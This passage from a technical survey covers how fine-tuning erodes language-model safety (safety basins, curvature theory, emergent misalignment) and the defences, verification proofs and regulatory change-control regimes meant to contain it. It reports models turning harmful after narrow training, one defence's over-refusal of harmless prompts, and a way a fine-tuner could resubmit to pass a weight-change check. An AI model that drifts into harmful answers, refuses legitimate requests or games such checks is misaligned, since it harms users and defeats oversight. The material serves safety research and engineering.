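Models tolerate random weight changes much better. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that aligned models kept refusing when their weights were moved a certain distance in random directions, but that refusals collapsed abruptly beyond it. The paper calls the safe region a "safety basin". The basin resembles an envelope, but a developer cannot use it as one because training does not move weights at random.

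A random change can be large overall and still barely move the model in any one direction, as with the noise in smoothing certificates. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to safety in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, arguing that if safety depends on only a few directions, a random update almost entirely misses them.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to meet a training objective, which may not include safety. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples from the Dolly instruction collection. At each step, they measured how far the weights had moved toward those of a model trained on harmful data. This distance rose steadily from 0 to 6.0 in the first phase, while the model's safety score fell from about 5 to 4. The distance then grew more slowly, but the safety score dropped below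 1.

That pattern fits a basin with a steep edge. It makes early checks unreliable, because a developer who tested after the first phase and extrapolated would have expected a small further loss.

The basin also changes with each update. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured a model's average margin of safety over 100 random directions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the margin fell from 78.5 to 57.0 after fine-tuning on 3,000 random Dolly examples. A basin measured around the base model therefore overstates how much random change the fine-tuned model can tolerate.

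### AsFT and the alignment direction

Some developers publish a model both before and after alignment. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtracted the unaligned weights from the aligned ones and called the result the alignment direction. They then compared how far a model could move along this direction, and along directions obtained by harmful fine-tuning, before it became unsafe. Llama-2-7B could move 13 times as far along the alignment direction, Qwen-2-7B 44 times as far, and Gemma-2-9B 67 times as far. Yang and colleagues describe the safe region as a "narrow safety basin", long in one direction and thin in others.

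Their method adds a penalty for leaving it:

training loss = task loss + λ × ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²,

where ΔW is the update, C extracts the part of it that lies along the alignment direction, I − C extracts the rest, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With only two weights and an alignment direction of (1, 0), an update of (0.3, 0.4) would incur a penalty of λ × 0.4², or 0.16λ. The movement of 0.3 along the alignment direction would cost nothing.

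Nearly all the reported results come from fine-tuning on data that includes harmful examples, usually 100 out of 1,000. Averaged over four tasks, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave unsafe answers to 35.5 percent of harmful requests after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning and 6.9 percent with AsFT. Task accuracy was slightly higher with AsFT, at 65.6 percent against 63.1. With the safest competing method, 10.8 percent of answers were unsafe. Ordinary fine-tuning on entirely harmless news-classification data did little damage, leaving the unsafe rate at 2.4 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for AsFT.

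When a developer has no unaligned weights, a variant of AsFT estimates the harmful directions from harmful data instead. In tests on datasets of different sizes, it reduced the average rate of unsafe answers from 14.8 percent to 9.0 percent, while the standard version reduced it to 3.2 percent.

These results show that the penalty works, but they are weaker evidence that it works because of the alignment direction. Yang and colleagues point out that harmful updates are almost perpendicular to that direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0006. But nearly any two directions in a space of billions of dimensions are close to perpendicular, as Bach and colleagues note about similar measurements. If the alignment direction is a single direction, well under a millionth of a harmful update's squared length lies along it, and the same may be true of a harmless update. AsFT would then penalise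 almost all of every update, much like a plain penalty on length. Yang and colleagues also tried penalising only movement along the alignment direction and found no benefit, but that result is expected whether AsFT works because of the alignment direction or because it limits the length of updates. A comparison with a plain length penalty could separate these explanations, but none of the six competing methods is a plain length penalty.

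### Which prompts a KL limit has to cover

Springer and colleagues connect the loss of alignment to the KL divergence. They describe an aligned skill, such as refusing dangerous requests, by a set of prompts and the ideal distribution of responses to each. The loss of that skill is the fall in the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal responses. If the base model already responds exactly as it should, then

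alignment loss = average of KL(base‖updated) over the alignment prompts.

The average KL divergence covers the prompts that test the skill, which may be nothing like the prompts in the fine-tuning data. Suppose a base model refuses a dangerous request with probability 0.99 and an update lowers this to 0.10. The divergence on that request is about 2.2 nats. If a developer measures KL only on the mathematics problems used for training, the result may be zero. Adding a few dangerous prompts would barely help, because they would have little weight in the average.

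The equation also assumes that the base model is ideal, so it treats the base model's mistakes as correct. Even on the right prompts, a limit on KL(base‖updated), with the terms in that order, would let the updated model give some harmful replies that the base model never gave.

Experiments broadly support the concern about prompts. Bach and colleagues trained three models on four harmless tasks in turn (general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension) and found that a KL penalty toward the aligned model had almost no benefit. With the penalty, the average rate of unsafe answers across the four stages fell from 36.7 to 33.5 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 44.2 to 43.6 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, but rose from 16.6 to 17.8 percent for Qwen3-4B. One would expect this from a penalty computed on task prompts, although a penalty that was too weak could give the same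 result.

Anchoring the model on safety prompts worked much better in *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025). The paper's most reliable method, DER, stores some harmful prompts with the aligned model's raw output scores, then penalises the squared difference from those scores during fine-tuning. This keeps the model's outputs close to the original ones where refusals matter, though it is not a KL penalty. After harmless mathematics training, a safety-trained Llama-2-7B answered 66.0 percent of harmful requests without DER and 0.5 percent with it, using only 250 stored prompts.

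Constraining the model on task prompts can sometimes work too. Alssum and colleagues also tried keeping the model's final internal state close to the aligned model's on the user's own training prompts, and the rate of unsafe answers fell to 2.7 percent. That figure calls for caution because the paper's main tables list identical rates for this method with harmless data and with 10 percent harmful data, on all three tasks. With 20 percent harmful data, the rate rose to 55.6 percent, compared with 3.5 percent for DER.

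The 250 stored prompts resemble the safety test because they, like many of the test prompts, are direct requests for harmful things. Good results on this test therefore do not show that the model's outputs stayed the same on honesty, medical advice or unusually phrased requests.

### How training can bend toward sensitive weights

Springer and colleagues go on to ask how an update on an unrelated task could damage refusals at all, given how few directions seem to matter. For small changes, the alignment loss is approximately

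½ × Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where Δθ is the change in the weights and F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how quickly the output probabilities respond to a change in each direction. In a direction with a curvature of 200, a move of 0.1 costs ½ × 200 × 0.1², or 1 nat. In a direction with a curvature of 0.002, the same move costs a hundred-thousandth of a nat. Springer and colleagues call the few directions with the highest curvature the sensitive subspace.

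Their theory applies when three conditions hold:

1. A few directions contain almost all the curvature.
2. The first gradient of the new task has almost no component in those directions.
3. As training moves the weights, the gradient turns toward those directions. The number γ measures how strongly it does so.

A model with two weights shows the effect. Let x be a weight that the new task uses and y a weight on which refusals depend, both starting at 0, and let the task's loss be −x − 0.1xy. The gradient with respect to y is zero at the start, so the task seems unrelated to refusals, but as soon as x grows, increasing y also lowers the task's loss. After training for a time t, x is about t and y is about 0.05t². If the alignment loss has a curvature of 8 in y, it is about ½ × 8 × (0.05t²)², or 0.01t⁴, which gives 0.01 nats at t = 1, 0.16 at t = 2 and about 0.8 at t = 3.

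The general result has the same form, with movement into the sensitive subspace growing as t² and the alignment loss as t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. A check on the first gradient would miss the problem. A developer could instead remove the part of every step that lies in the sensitive subspace, but Springer and colleagues warn that the sensitive directions change during training. Measurements by Guo and colleagues support this. After training on 100 harmless examples, the highest curvature for refusals in one part of the final layer was 11.2 times its earlier value.

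The theorem has important gaps. It assumes continuous training with infinitely small steps, and its lower bound on the movement is

½γt² − εt − (terms of order t³),

where ε is the small component that the first gradient may have in the sensitive subspace. This bound is negative until t exceeds about 2ε/γ. The separate bound on the loss has an error that grows with the cube of the total movement, which is itself roughly proportional to t. For small t, an error of order t³ is larger than the predicted t⁴, so the fourth-power law does not follow from the two stated bounds alone. Springer and colleagues describe the loss of alignment as inevitable under their conditions, but they did not measure γ, because doing so for a large model takes too much computation. Their main experiments do not track the loss over training time either.

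The experiments instead test the first condition and the link between curvature and harm. The researchers estimated the curvature from 100 safe responses, compressing each block of weights to 4,096 numbers. A few directions dominated, as the theory requires. This is weaker support than it looks, because if each response contributes one gradient, the estimate can have nonzero curvature in at most 100 directions.

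They then fine-tuned two small models on several datasets. A language model rated the models' responses to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | LLaMA-3.2-3B, LoRA | LLaMA-3.2-3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries, harmless | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
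| 100 mathematics problems, harmless | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Fine-tuning LLaMA with LoRA did not increase harmfulness on either harmless dataset shown here, although Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning did. Training on the same 100 mathematics problems left that model as safe as before but made Qwen give seriously harmful answers. A limit on the amount or subject of the training data would therefore have to differ from model to model.

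To predict the damage, the researchers put each finished update into the curvature formula and called the result the overlap score. When they trained all the weights, the score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones. It did not separate out 100 Alpaca examples that other researchers' method had picked as risky, although training on them raised LLaMA's harmfulness to 3.70. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, which the curvature of the original model does not describe. This limitation is serious because developers use LoRA widely.

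### Whether safety has directions of its own

AsFT penalises updates perpendicular to its alignment direction, while Springer and colleagues treat updates perpendicular to their sensitive subspace as safe at first. The two claims do not directly conflict, because they concern different directions. A model can move far along the alignment direction and stay safe, but a short move within the sensitive subspace does great damage. In a model with three weights, the alignment direction might lie along the first and the sensitive subspace along the second. Changing the second weight is dangerous on both accounts, since the change is perpendicular to the alignment direction and lies in the sensitive subspace. The accounts differ on the third weight, where AsFT applies its penalty but the curvature formula predicts almost no harm.

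Both approaches would be more useful if a developer could block the directions that matter for safety without blocking anything else. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025) looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models and did not find them. They took the difference between the aligned and unaligned weights and extracted its strongest directions. They then compared the part of a new update that lay in those directions with the part that lay in equally many random directions. The part in the strongest directions had more effect whatever the training taught, improving mathematics more after mathematics training and causing more harm after harmful training.

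They also trained models on a mixture of 80 percent mathematics and 20 percent harmful examples, then removed the strongest alignment directions from the update. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. When they compared the main directions of different updates, the useful and harmful updates often overlapped most. If safety had a separate subspace, the harmful and alignment updates should have overlapped most.

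Ponkshe and colleagues did not test the curvature-based subspace, so their findings do not refute Springer and colleagues. Refusals can be very sensitive to changes along a direction that is also important for mathematics. An envelope that excludes that direction protects safety but also prevents some useful learning.

### Emergent misalignment

Some narrow updates change behaviour far outside their subject. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting self-harm when asked for everyday advice. They called this emergent misalignment. The training data in these experiments are usually harmful, but often so subtly that a quick review might miss the harm.

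Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that rank-one LoRA can produce emergent misalignment, and that the effect occurs in models with as few as half a billion weights. Lower rank may even increase misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-32B was trained to write insecure code, the share of misaligned answers among its coherent prose responses fell from 15.8 to 3.1 percent as the rank rose from 1 to 64. The pattern did not appear in the 14-billion-weight version, so the paper attributes it to the larger model and not to low-rank training in general.

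Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared ways to prevent the effect. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security, then asked it general questions. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to those questions.

| Training data | No defence | KL penalty | Penalty on internal features | Selected safe examples added |
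|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Law | 25.3 | 2.2 | 26.8 | 0.8 |
| Medicine | 19.8 | 1.6 | 20.2 | 1.5 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 24.4 | 1.3 |

The KL penalty cut misalignment more than tenfold in every case, even though Kaczér and colleagues computed it only on the training prompts. It worked better here than in the experiments of Bach and colleagues because the training data were harmful, and a penalty on the training prompts makes the harmful answers harder to learn. For instance, the model's rate of bad answers to new questions about code fell from 51.6 to 25.7 percent. With harmless data, there are no harmful answers to learn, and the damage to refusals occurs on prompts that the penalty does not cover.

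Kaczér and colleagues also tested what the KL penalty prevents a model from learning. They wrote algebra problems that gave familiar symbols new meanings, such as using a plus sign for another operation. Ordinary fine-tuning reached between 30 and 38 percent accuracy on the three versions with changed meanings, while the penalised model scored 0 or 1 percent on all of them. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, accuracy was 44.6 percent with the penalty and 41.6 percent without it. A KL limit can therefore prevent a model from learning a task if the base model assigns very low probability to the correct answers, but it does not necessarily block new knowledge.

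The protection may also last only as long as the penalty is applied. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues (2026) in which a little further training without the penalty was enough for misalignment to spread again. An organisation that fine-tunes a model several times would have to apply the penalty every time.

### Defences and their costs

Several defences from 2025 and 2026 kept most of a model's safety. The rates below come from different tests, so they can be compared within a row but not between rows.

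| Defence | Training data | Unsafe or misaligned answers, without and with the defence | Effect on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER (Alssum and colleagues) | Harmless mathematics | 66.0% → 0.5% | Accuracy 24.8% → 22.0% |
| DER (Alssum and colleagues) | Mathematics with 10% harmful data | 76.7% → 2.3% | Accuracy 22.4% → 20.8% |
| Leaving out high-gradient examples (Bach and colleagues) | Four harmless tasks, Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% → 10.2% | Average score 59.1% → 60.9% |
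| AsFT (Yang and colleagues) | Four tasks with 10% harmful data | 35.5% → 6.9% | Accuracy 63.1% → 65.6% |
| Selected safe examples (Kaczér and colleagues) | Harmful answers in four fields | 18.8% → 1.0% | Harmful task still learned |

DER's main drawback is excessive caution. After training with 10 percent harmful data, the protected model refused 14.4 percent of harmless prompts that looked suspicious, compared with 1.3 percent for the unprotected model. The comparison makes the unprotected model look better than it is, because that model refused hardly anything, but a customer would still notice the difference.

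Bach and colleagues' method needs no safety data. Within each batch, it trains only on the 20 percent of examples whose gradients are closest to the median length, which excludes the examples that would change the weights most. This takes 51 percent more computation. Results were less reliable on Llama-3.1-8B, where the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 44.2 to 18.3 percent but varied greatly between stages of training. Capping the length of each gradient did little, reducing the rate for Qwen2.5-7B only to 31.2 percent. Selecting examples worked better than capping gradients, which suggests that the direction of the steps matters more than their size.

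Kaczér and colleagues' method mixes in ordinary, harmless examples equal to 5 percent of the training data, choosing those to which an aligned model assigns much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models do. The method had little effect on the invented algebra tasks where the KL penalty failed. But it prevents only the spread of misalignment to other subjects. The model trained on insecure code still gave bad answers to 52.8 percent of new coding questions, about the same as without the defence. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted customers to be able to teach a model narrow behaviour. But if a developer's specification forbids insecure code, the model still violates it about as often as it would without the defence.

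## Checking and approving an update before release

The envelope's safety guarantee covers only models inside it, so someone has to check that the released model is inside (premise 3). Anyone with the weights from before and after the update can do this easily, because a program can measure the change directly. An update that fails the check may still be safe, because an envelope usually leaves out many harmless models. The developer can then move the weights back inside the envelope, keep the old model, or verify the new one separately.

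The check is harder when the developer keeps the weights secret. A regulator or customer may then have to rely on the developer's claim that an update stayed within its limits.

### Proving a limit on secret weights

*Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) proposes cryptographic proofs for cases where an untrusted fine-tuner updates a trusted provider's base model and a verifier, such as a regulator, limits how much it may change. The provider and the fine-tuner each publish a commitment to their model, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. The fine-tuner then proves that the two committed models differ by no more than the verifier allows. The limit can apply to the length of the change, its rank, or the number of weights changed.

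The low-rank proof applies to one weight matrix at a time. It uses the fact that a matrix has rank at most r exactly when it is a sum of r products of a column vector and a row vector.

1. The provider and the fine-tuner write their matrices as polynomials whose coefficients are the weights, P(X, Y) = Σ Wᵢⱼ XⁱYʲ, and commit to them. The weights become whole numbers, and all arithmetic is modulo a very large prime q.
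2. The fine-tuner commits to r pairs of polynomials, fₖ(X) and gₖ(Y), one pair for each column and row.
3. The verifier picks a random point (x, y).
4. The fine-tuner gives the value of every committed polynomial at that point, with a proof that each value matches its commitment.
5. The verifier accepts if P_new(x, y) − P_base(x, y) = Σ fₖ(x) gₖ(y).

Suppose an update adds 1 and 2 to the first row of a two-by-two matrix, and 3 and 6 to the second. The second row of changes is three times the first, so the update has rank one, and its polynomial 1 + 2Y + 3X + 6XY factors into (1 + 3X)(1 + 2Y). At X = 2 and Y = 5, both forms equal 77. If the fine-tuner secretly adds 7 instead of 6 to the last weight, the expanded polynomial becomes 87 while the factored form still equals 77, so the check fails.

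A dishonest fine-tuner could commit to other pairs, but if the rank is above r, no pairs make the two sides equal everywhere. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the two sides then differ by a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 8,190, which is zero at no more than a fraction 8,190/q of the points. With the prime that Shang and colleagues name, the chance of accepting a false claim is about 2⁻²⁴². They give 2⁻²⁴³ because they take the prime to be slightly larger than it is.

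The check is exact, so it doesn't tolerate rounding errors. If the fine-tuner adds a LoRA matrix to the original weights and rounds the results, these errors will normally give the difference between the new and original weights full rank, and the verifier will reject a valid update. To avoid this, the fine-tuner has to store the sum at full precision.

Shang and colleagues tried the system on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, after fine-tuning it with rank-8 LoRA. They limited the rank of the changes to the attention matrices, the length of the changes to the feedforward layers, and the number of changed weights in the token embedding. The complete proof took about six minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check. It was 1.7 megabytes, compared with 216 megabytes for the full list of changes. When they lowered the rank limit to 4, the verifier rejected all 48 attention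 matrices. These times come from a prototype that only simulates the polynomial commitments, so a secure version could be slower.

The proofs do not cover weight boxes, the envelopes with the best-developed safety certificates. A general-purpose proof system could handle a box, but the work would grow with the number of weights. Shang and colleagues put such a system's proving time at about 11 hours for a length limit on one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. A model with 7 billion weights has as many weights as 417 of these matrices, so at that rate the proof would take one machine about 190 days. A box would probably take at least as long, since it requires a separate comparison for every weight.

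A larger problem is that the limits these proofs enforce are not known to be safe. In earlier experiments, LoRA updates of the same rank produced both safe and unsafe models, and even rank-one updates could cause emergent misalignment. A proof that an update has rank 8 therefore shows that the update is inside the envelope (premise 3), but premise 2 is false because some updates inside that envelope are unsafe. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that compliance "does not guarantee correctness or benign behavior of the resulting model", and recommend testing behaviour as well. The verifier also needs some assurance that users are served the committed model.

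### A gap in the proof for length limits

A length limit is more useful for safety, because smoothing certificates have this form. To test whether an update has length ε or less, Shang and colleagues give every weight change a random plus or minus sign and add them all up. They repeat this m times, and the verifier accepts if every sum lies between −τ and τ, where

τ = ε × √(2 ln(2m/δ))

and δ is the accepted chance of error. The fine-tuner proves the sums correct without revealing them. With the 40 sums and δ = 0.005 of their experiments, τ is 4.4ε.

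The paper correctly shows that an update within the limit passes at least 99.5 percent of the time. It also states that an update longer than about 1.35ε will almost certainly fail, but its proof of this is wrong. The proof needs a lower bound on the probability of a large sum, but it uses an inequality that gives only an upper bound. The full proof in the appendix repeats the error.

The claim is also false. If an update changes a single weight by 4ε, every sum is either 4ε or −4ε. Both are inside the threshold, so the update always passes although it is four times too long. The Paley-Zygmund inequality does support a weaker guarantee that any update longer than about 7ε fails at least 99.5 percent of the time. A developer whose certificate covers a distance of 0.7 should therefore run the test with ε = 0.1. A better test would average the squares of the sums, since the expected value of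 each square equals the squared length of the update.

The experimental results don't fit the published formula either. Shang and colleagues report that the verifier rejected 498 of 500 updates of length 1.5ε, with the excess spread evenly over the weights. With a threshold of 4.4ε, it should have rejected only about 13 percent.

An error rate of 0.5 percent is also too high when the fine-tuner can try again. The prototype computes the random signs from the commitments, so the fine-tuner can get new signs by making a fresh commitment to the same weights. An update with a 0.5 percent chance of passing would need about 200 attempts, which would take about an hour at the reported 19 seconds per proof for a large matrix. The verifier can prevent this by choosing the signs after the fine-tuner has committed. The low-rank proof does not have this problem, because nobody can make anywhere near 2²⁴²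 attempts.

### Verifying each new model

A developer can also verify the updated model directly, without using the envelope. Premises 2 and 3 are then unnecessary, because the evidence is about the exact weights the developer will release. The drawback is that the developer must repeat the verification after every update.

For small networks, verifiers can prove claims about every input in a continuous range by splitting the problem into cases. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − x for x between −1 and 1, and the specification requires the result never to be negative. Interval bounds treat the two terms as independent and give a range from −1 to 2, which includes negative values and so can't prove the specification. If the verifier splits the problem at zero, the result is 0 for positive x and −x for negative x, so the specification holds. Larger networks may need many splits, which form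 a tree.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) introduced IVAN, a method that reuses this tree after an update. If training changes the example to ReLU(1.1x) − x, the split at zero still works, and the verifier only has to recompute the two bounds. If training changes it to ReLU(0.9x) − x, the recomputed bound for positive x falls to −0.1 and reveals a real violation. Because the verifier recomputes the bounds, reusing the splits is safe even when they are poor choices for the new network.

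This step alone saves only about half the work. A tree that ends in 100 cases has 199 nodes, and a verifier starting from scratch computes a bound at each node, while one that starts from the final cases computes only 100. IVAN can save more by modifying the old tree and favouring the kinds of split that worked well before. According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), systematic use of incremental solving in neural network verification is still limited. That paper reuses results in a different situation, where the network stays the same and the specification or input range changes, so it helps with premise 4.

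Differential verification compares the updated network with the old one directly. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 1, an update raises the weight to 1.05, and inputs lie between 0 and 1. Both networks receive the same input x, so their outputs differ by 0.05x, which is at most 0.05. Analysing the networks separately would give output ranges of 0 to 1 and 0 to 1.05, which show only that the difference lies between −1 and 1.05. If the output is the gap in favour of a safe action, and it was at least 0.2 throughout some region before the update, an update that changes it by at most 0.05 leaves it at 0.15 or more there.

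*Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) applies this idea in a tool called VeryDiff, which uses zonotopes to track the difference between two networks through every layer. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) shows the benefit using two identical networks, where the tracked difference is exactly zero but separate analyses cannot rule out a difference. On networks that classify handwritten digits, tracking the difference helped VeryDiff prove that outputs stayed close over larger ranges of inputs. Tracking slowed proofs that both networks always choose the same top class, but it helped in two groups of tests where the networks had to agree only on confident answers.

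A new network proven to behave like the old one also shares the old one's mistakes, so the proof still depends on premise 1. If the update was meant to change the model's answers in some region, the developer has to verify that region another way.

### Keeping the old policy unless the new one passes a test

When a proof is not feasible, the developer can use a statistical test. In 2015, Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh introduced one such method for reinforcement learning, called high-confidence policy improvement. It uses recorded runs of the old policy, so the developer can test the new policy before running it.

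The developer trains a candidate on one part of the recorded data and tests it on the rest. Each test run is weighted by its probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the old policy. If the candidate is twice as likely as the old policy to take each of the ten actions in a run, that run has a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The developer then calculates a lower limit on the candidate's average reward at a stated confidence level. The candidate replaces the old policy only if this limit is above the required level.

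The weighting makes long runs a problem because a few of them can dominate the result. In the robot experiment of Cloete and colleagues, the ratio of action probabilities was capped at 1.12 per step, so a run of 21 steps could become up to 10.8 times as likely. With 10,000 recorded runs and 99 percent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality would then need a margin of 0.16 on a violation probability. The bound proved in advance from the same cap was about 0.1, which in this case is a stronger guarantee than the test gives. Thomas and colleagues used tighter inequalities than Hoeffding's, as well as approximate tests that need less data but do not strictly guarantee the stated error rate.

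The risk of error also adds up over many updates. To keep the total risk at 5 percent over 20 updates, the developer can allow only 0.25 percent for each.

### When proof in advance saves work

For a finite list of cases, checking an updated policy takes one pass over the list. A search for a safe weight box might need 700 passes, each with up to four times as much arithmetic, so it could take as much computation as 2,800 checks, not counting the computation needed to adjust the box. Unless the developer expects thousands of updates, certifying the box in advance takes more computation than it saves. Its main advantage is that training cannot end in a failed check, which matters for a robot that keeps learning with nobody there to test it.

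Checking each update afresh can be slow when the check covers a continuous range of inputs. A policy with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units, like the frozen-lake policy of Anisimov and colleagues, has up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of active and inactive units. Verifiers usually need to examine only a tiny fraction of these, but nobody can guarantee that in advance. Certifying a weight box involves the same difficulty, because the certificate has to cover a range of weights as well as the same inputs.

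An advance certificate would save the most testing when failures are rare. Without one, the developer would have to repeat millions of failure-free trials for every update. This saving is mostly theoretical at present because the certificates available for large models cover only tiny changes.

The two approaches also work together. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) verifies a network whose weights are intervals and reuses the result while updates stay inside those intervals. When an update leaves the intervals, the developer can use methods that reuse the case splits from the earlier verification. If only the last layer changes, a third method reuses earlier calculations.

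### Planned changes to medical devices

Regulators have a similar problem with AI products that change after approval. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the manufacturer of an AI-enabled medical device use its original application to request approval of future changes, which it describes in a predetermined change control plan. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) dates the first final guidance on these plans to December 2024. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), from August 2025.

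In a plan's three parts, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make each described change without another marketing submission. A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules for modified devices, which can require a new submission.

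Approving a plan means approving a procedure for producing and testing new versions, since the versions do not exist yet. The guidance consists of recommendations and does not call for proof that every model the procedure could produce will be safe. How much protection a plan gives therefore depends on its tests.

A hypothetical plan for stroke-detection software lets the manufacturer retrain it on scans from new machines and release the result if it detects at least 92 percent of the strokes in 500 new test cases. A version with a true detection rate of 91 percent has about a 24 percent chance of passing. If the manufacturer can try ten such versions, each on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is 94 percent. The plan could limit the number of attempts or require a statistical margin, but the margin would be large. Under Hoeffding's inequality, 99 percent confidence that the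 true rate is at least 92 percent requires a measured rate of 98.8 percent on 500 cases.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to show, through a conformity assessment, that the systems meet its requirements. Under paragraph 4 of *Article 43*, a provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

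*Recital 128*, in the Act's preamble, adds that the initial assessment must have covered these changes. It describes continued learning as the system automatically adapting how it carries out its functions, so a developer who retrains a model offline and releases a new version may fall outside the exemption for continued learning. The change would then be judged by whether it could affect compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

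A provider could define the permitted changes as a region, for example by setting limits on weights or measured performance, but the article requires neither this nor a proof that every permitted change is safe. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring and education, the provider also carries out the assessment itself, so it both chooses the permitted changes and judges whether they are acceptable. In the United States, by contrast, the FDA reviews the plan.

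The exemption has little practical effect yet. When the European Union amended the Act in 2026, it left paragraph 4 unchanged but postponed the requirements that a conformity assessment checks. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, so an update could bring an older system under the Act for the first time.

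### Comparison with a reference model

Large general-purpose models have separate rules, which already apply. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the 2026 amendment did not postpone them. Providers of the most advanced models can use a voluntary code to demonstrate compliance, although following it is not conclusive evidence. The code's safety section is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025).

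The code reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For each type of serious risk, the provider must meet these conditions:

- It does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the risk to arise.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
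- It knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies, safeguards or other characteristics that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to believe the risk has increased.

The provider must also leave a margin for uncertainty. If the new model qualifies, the provider does not need independent external evaluators, and it may be able to skip the six-monthly update to its safety report and the public summary.

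This resembles a trust region, but the benchmark condition limits capability, and a model can become less safe without becoming more capable. In tests by Guo and colleagues, fine-tuning on harmless data made Llama-3.1-8B unsafe and also lowered its score on a knowledge test, so the updated model would easily meet the benchmark condition. The condition on safeguards and tendencies should exclude it, but only if the provider has tested refusals and knows they have weakened.

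The requirements for the reference model correspond to premise 1. The reference model must normally have passed a full risk assessment, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report. But a model released before the code was published in July 2025 can qualify without that assessment if the provider understands the model well enough and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The comparison may therefore start from a model that nobody has assessed to the code's standard.

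The code also seems to allow a new version that completes its own assessment to become the reference for the next one. Each version could then avoid external evaluation by resembling its predecessor, and small rises in benchmark scores could add up across versions.

The code has a partial safeguard against large updates. If further training materially changes a model's capabilities or tendencies, the provider must complete a full risk assessment and update its report before releasing the new version, although it can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do everything it skipped, and the new model can remain in use during that time even though the basis for its exemption is gone.

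### Using a certified region in an approved plan

None of these rules requires a proven region, but a manufacturer could include one in an FDA plan. For software with a small classifier on top of a fixed network, the plan could describe the permitted changes as a weight box, specify clipping the weights to that box as the method for introducing a change, and include the certified minimum accuracy in the impact assessment. The regulator could then check the proof once, and each update would only need its weights compared with the box's limits.

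The certificate would cover only the kind of data used to compute it. If a hospital buys a new scanner, every model in the box could still meet its certified accuracy on the old images and perform badly on the new ones. A plan that also requires a test on current scans before each release can catch this failure.

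## Switching to a verified fallback controller

A developer can also bound the states of the running system, as a Simplex architecture does. The envelope is then a set of allowed positions, speeds and other physical quantities, and no update to the policy's weights changes it.

### The Simplex architecture

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, presented Simplex as a way to upgrade factory and defence systems while they run, even if the new software contains errors. They describe a plant whose line manager blocked an improvement in yield and quality because the last attempt to change the control code had halted production.

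The standard protection against faults was to run copies of the software on several computers and follow the majority. This leads to what Sha and colleagues call the "upgrade paradox". If engineers upgrade one computer in three, the other two outvote it, so the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the faulty copies outvote the good one and the system fails.

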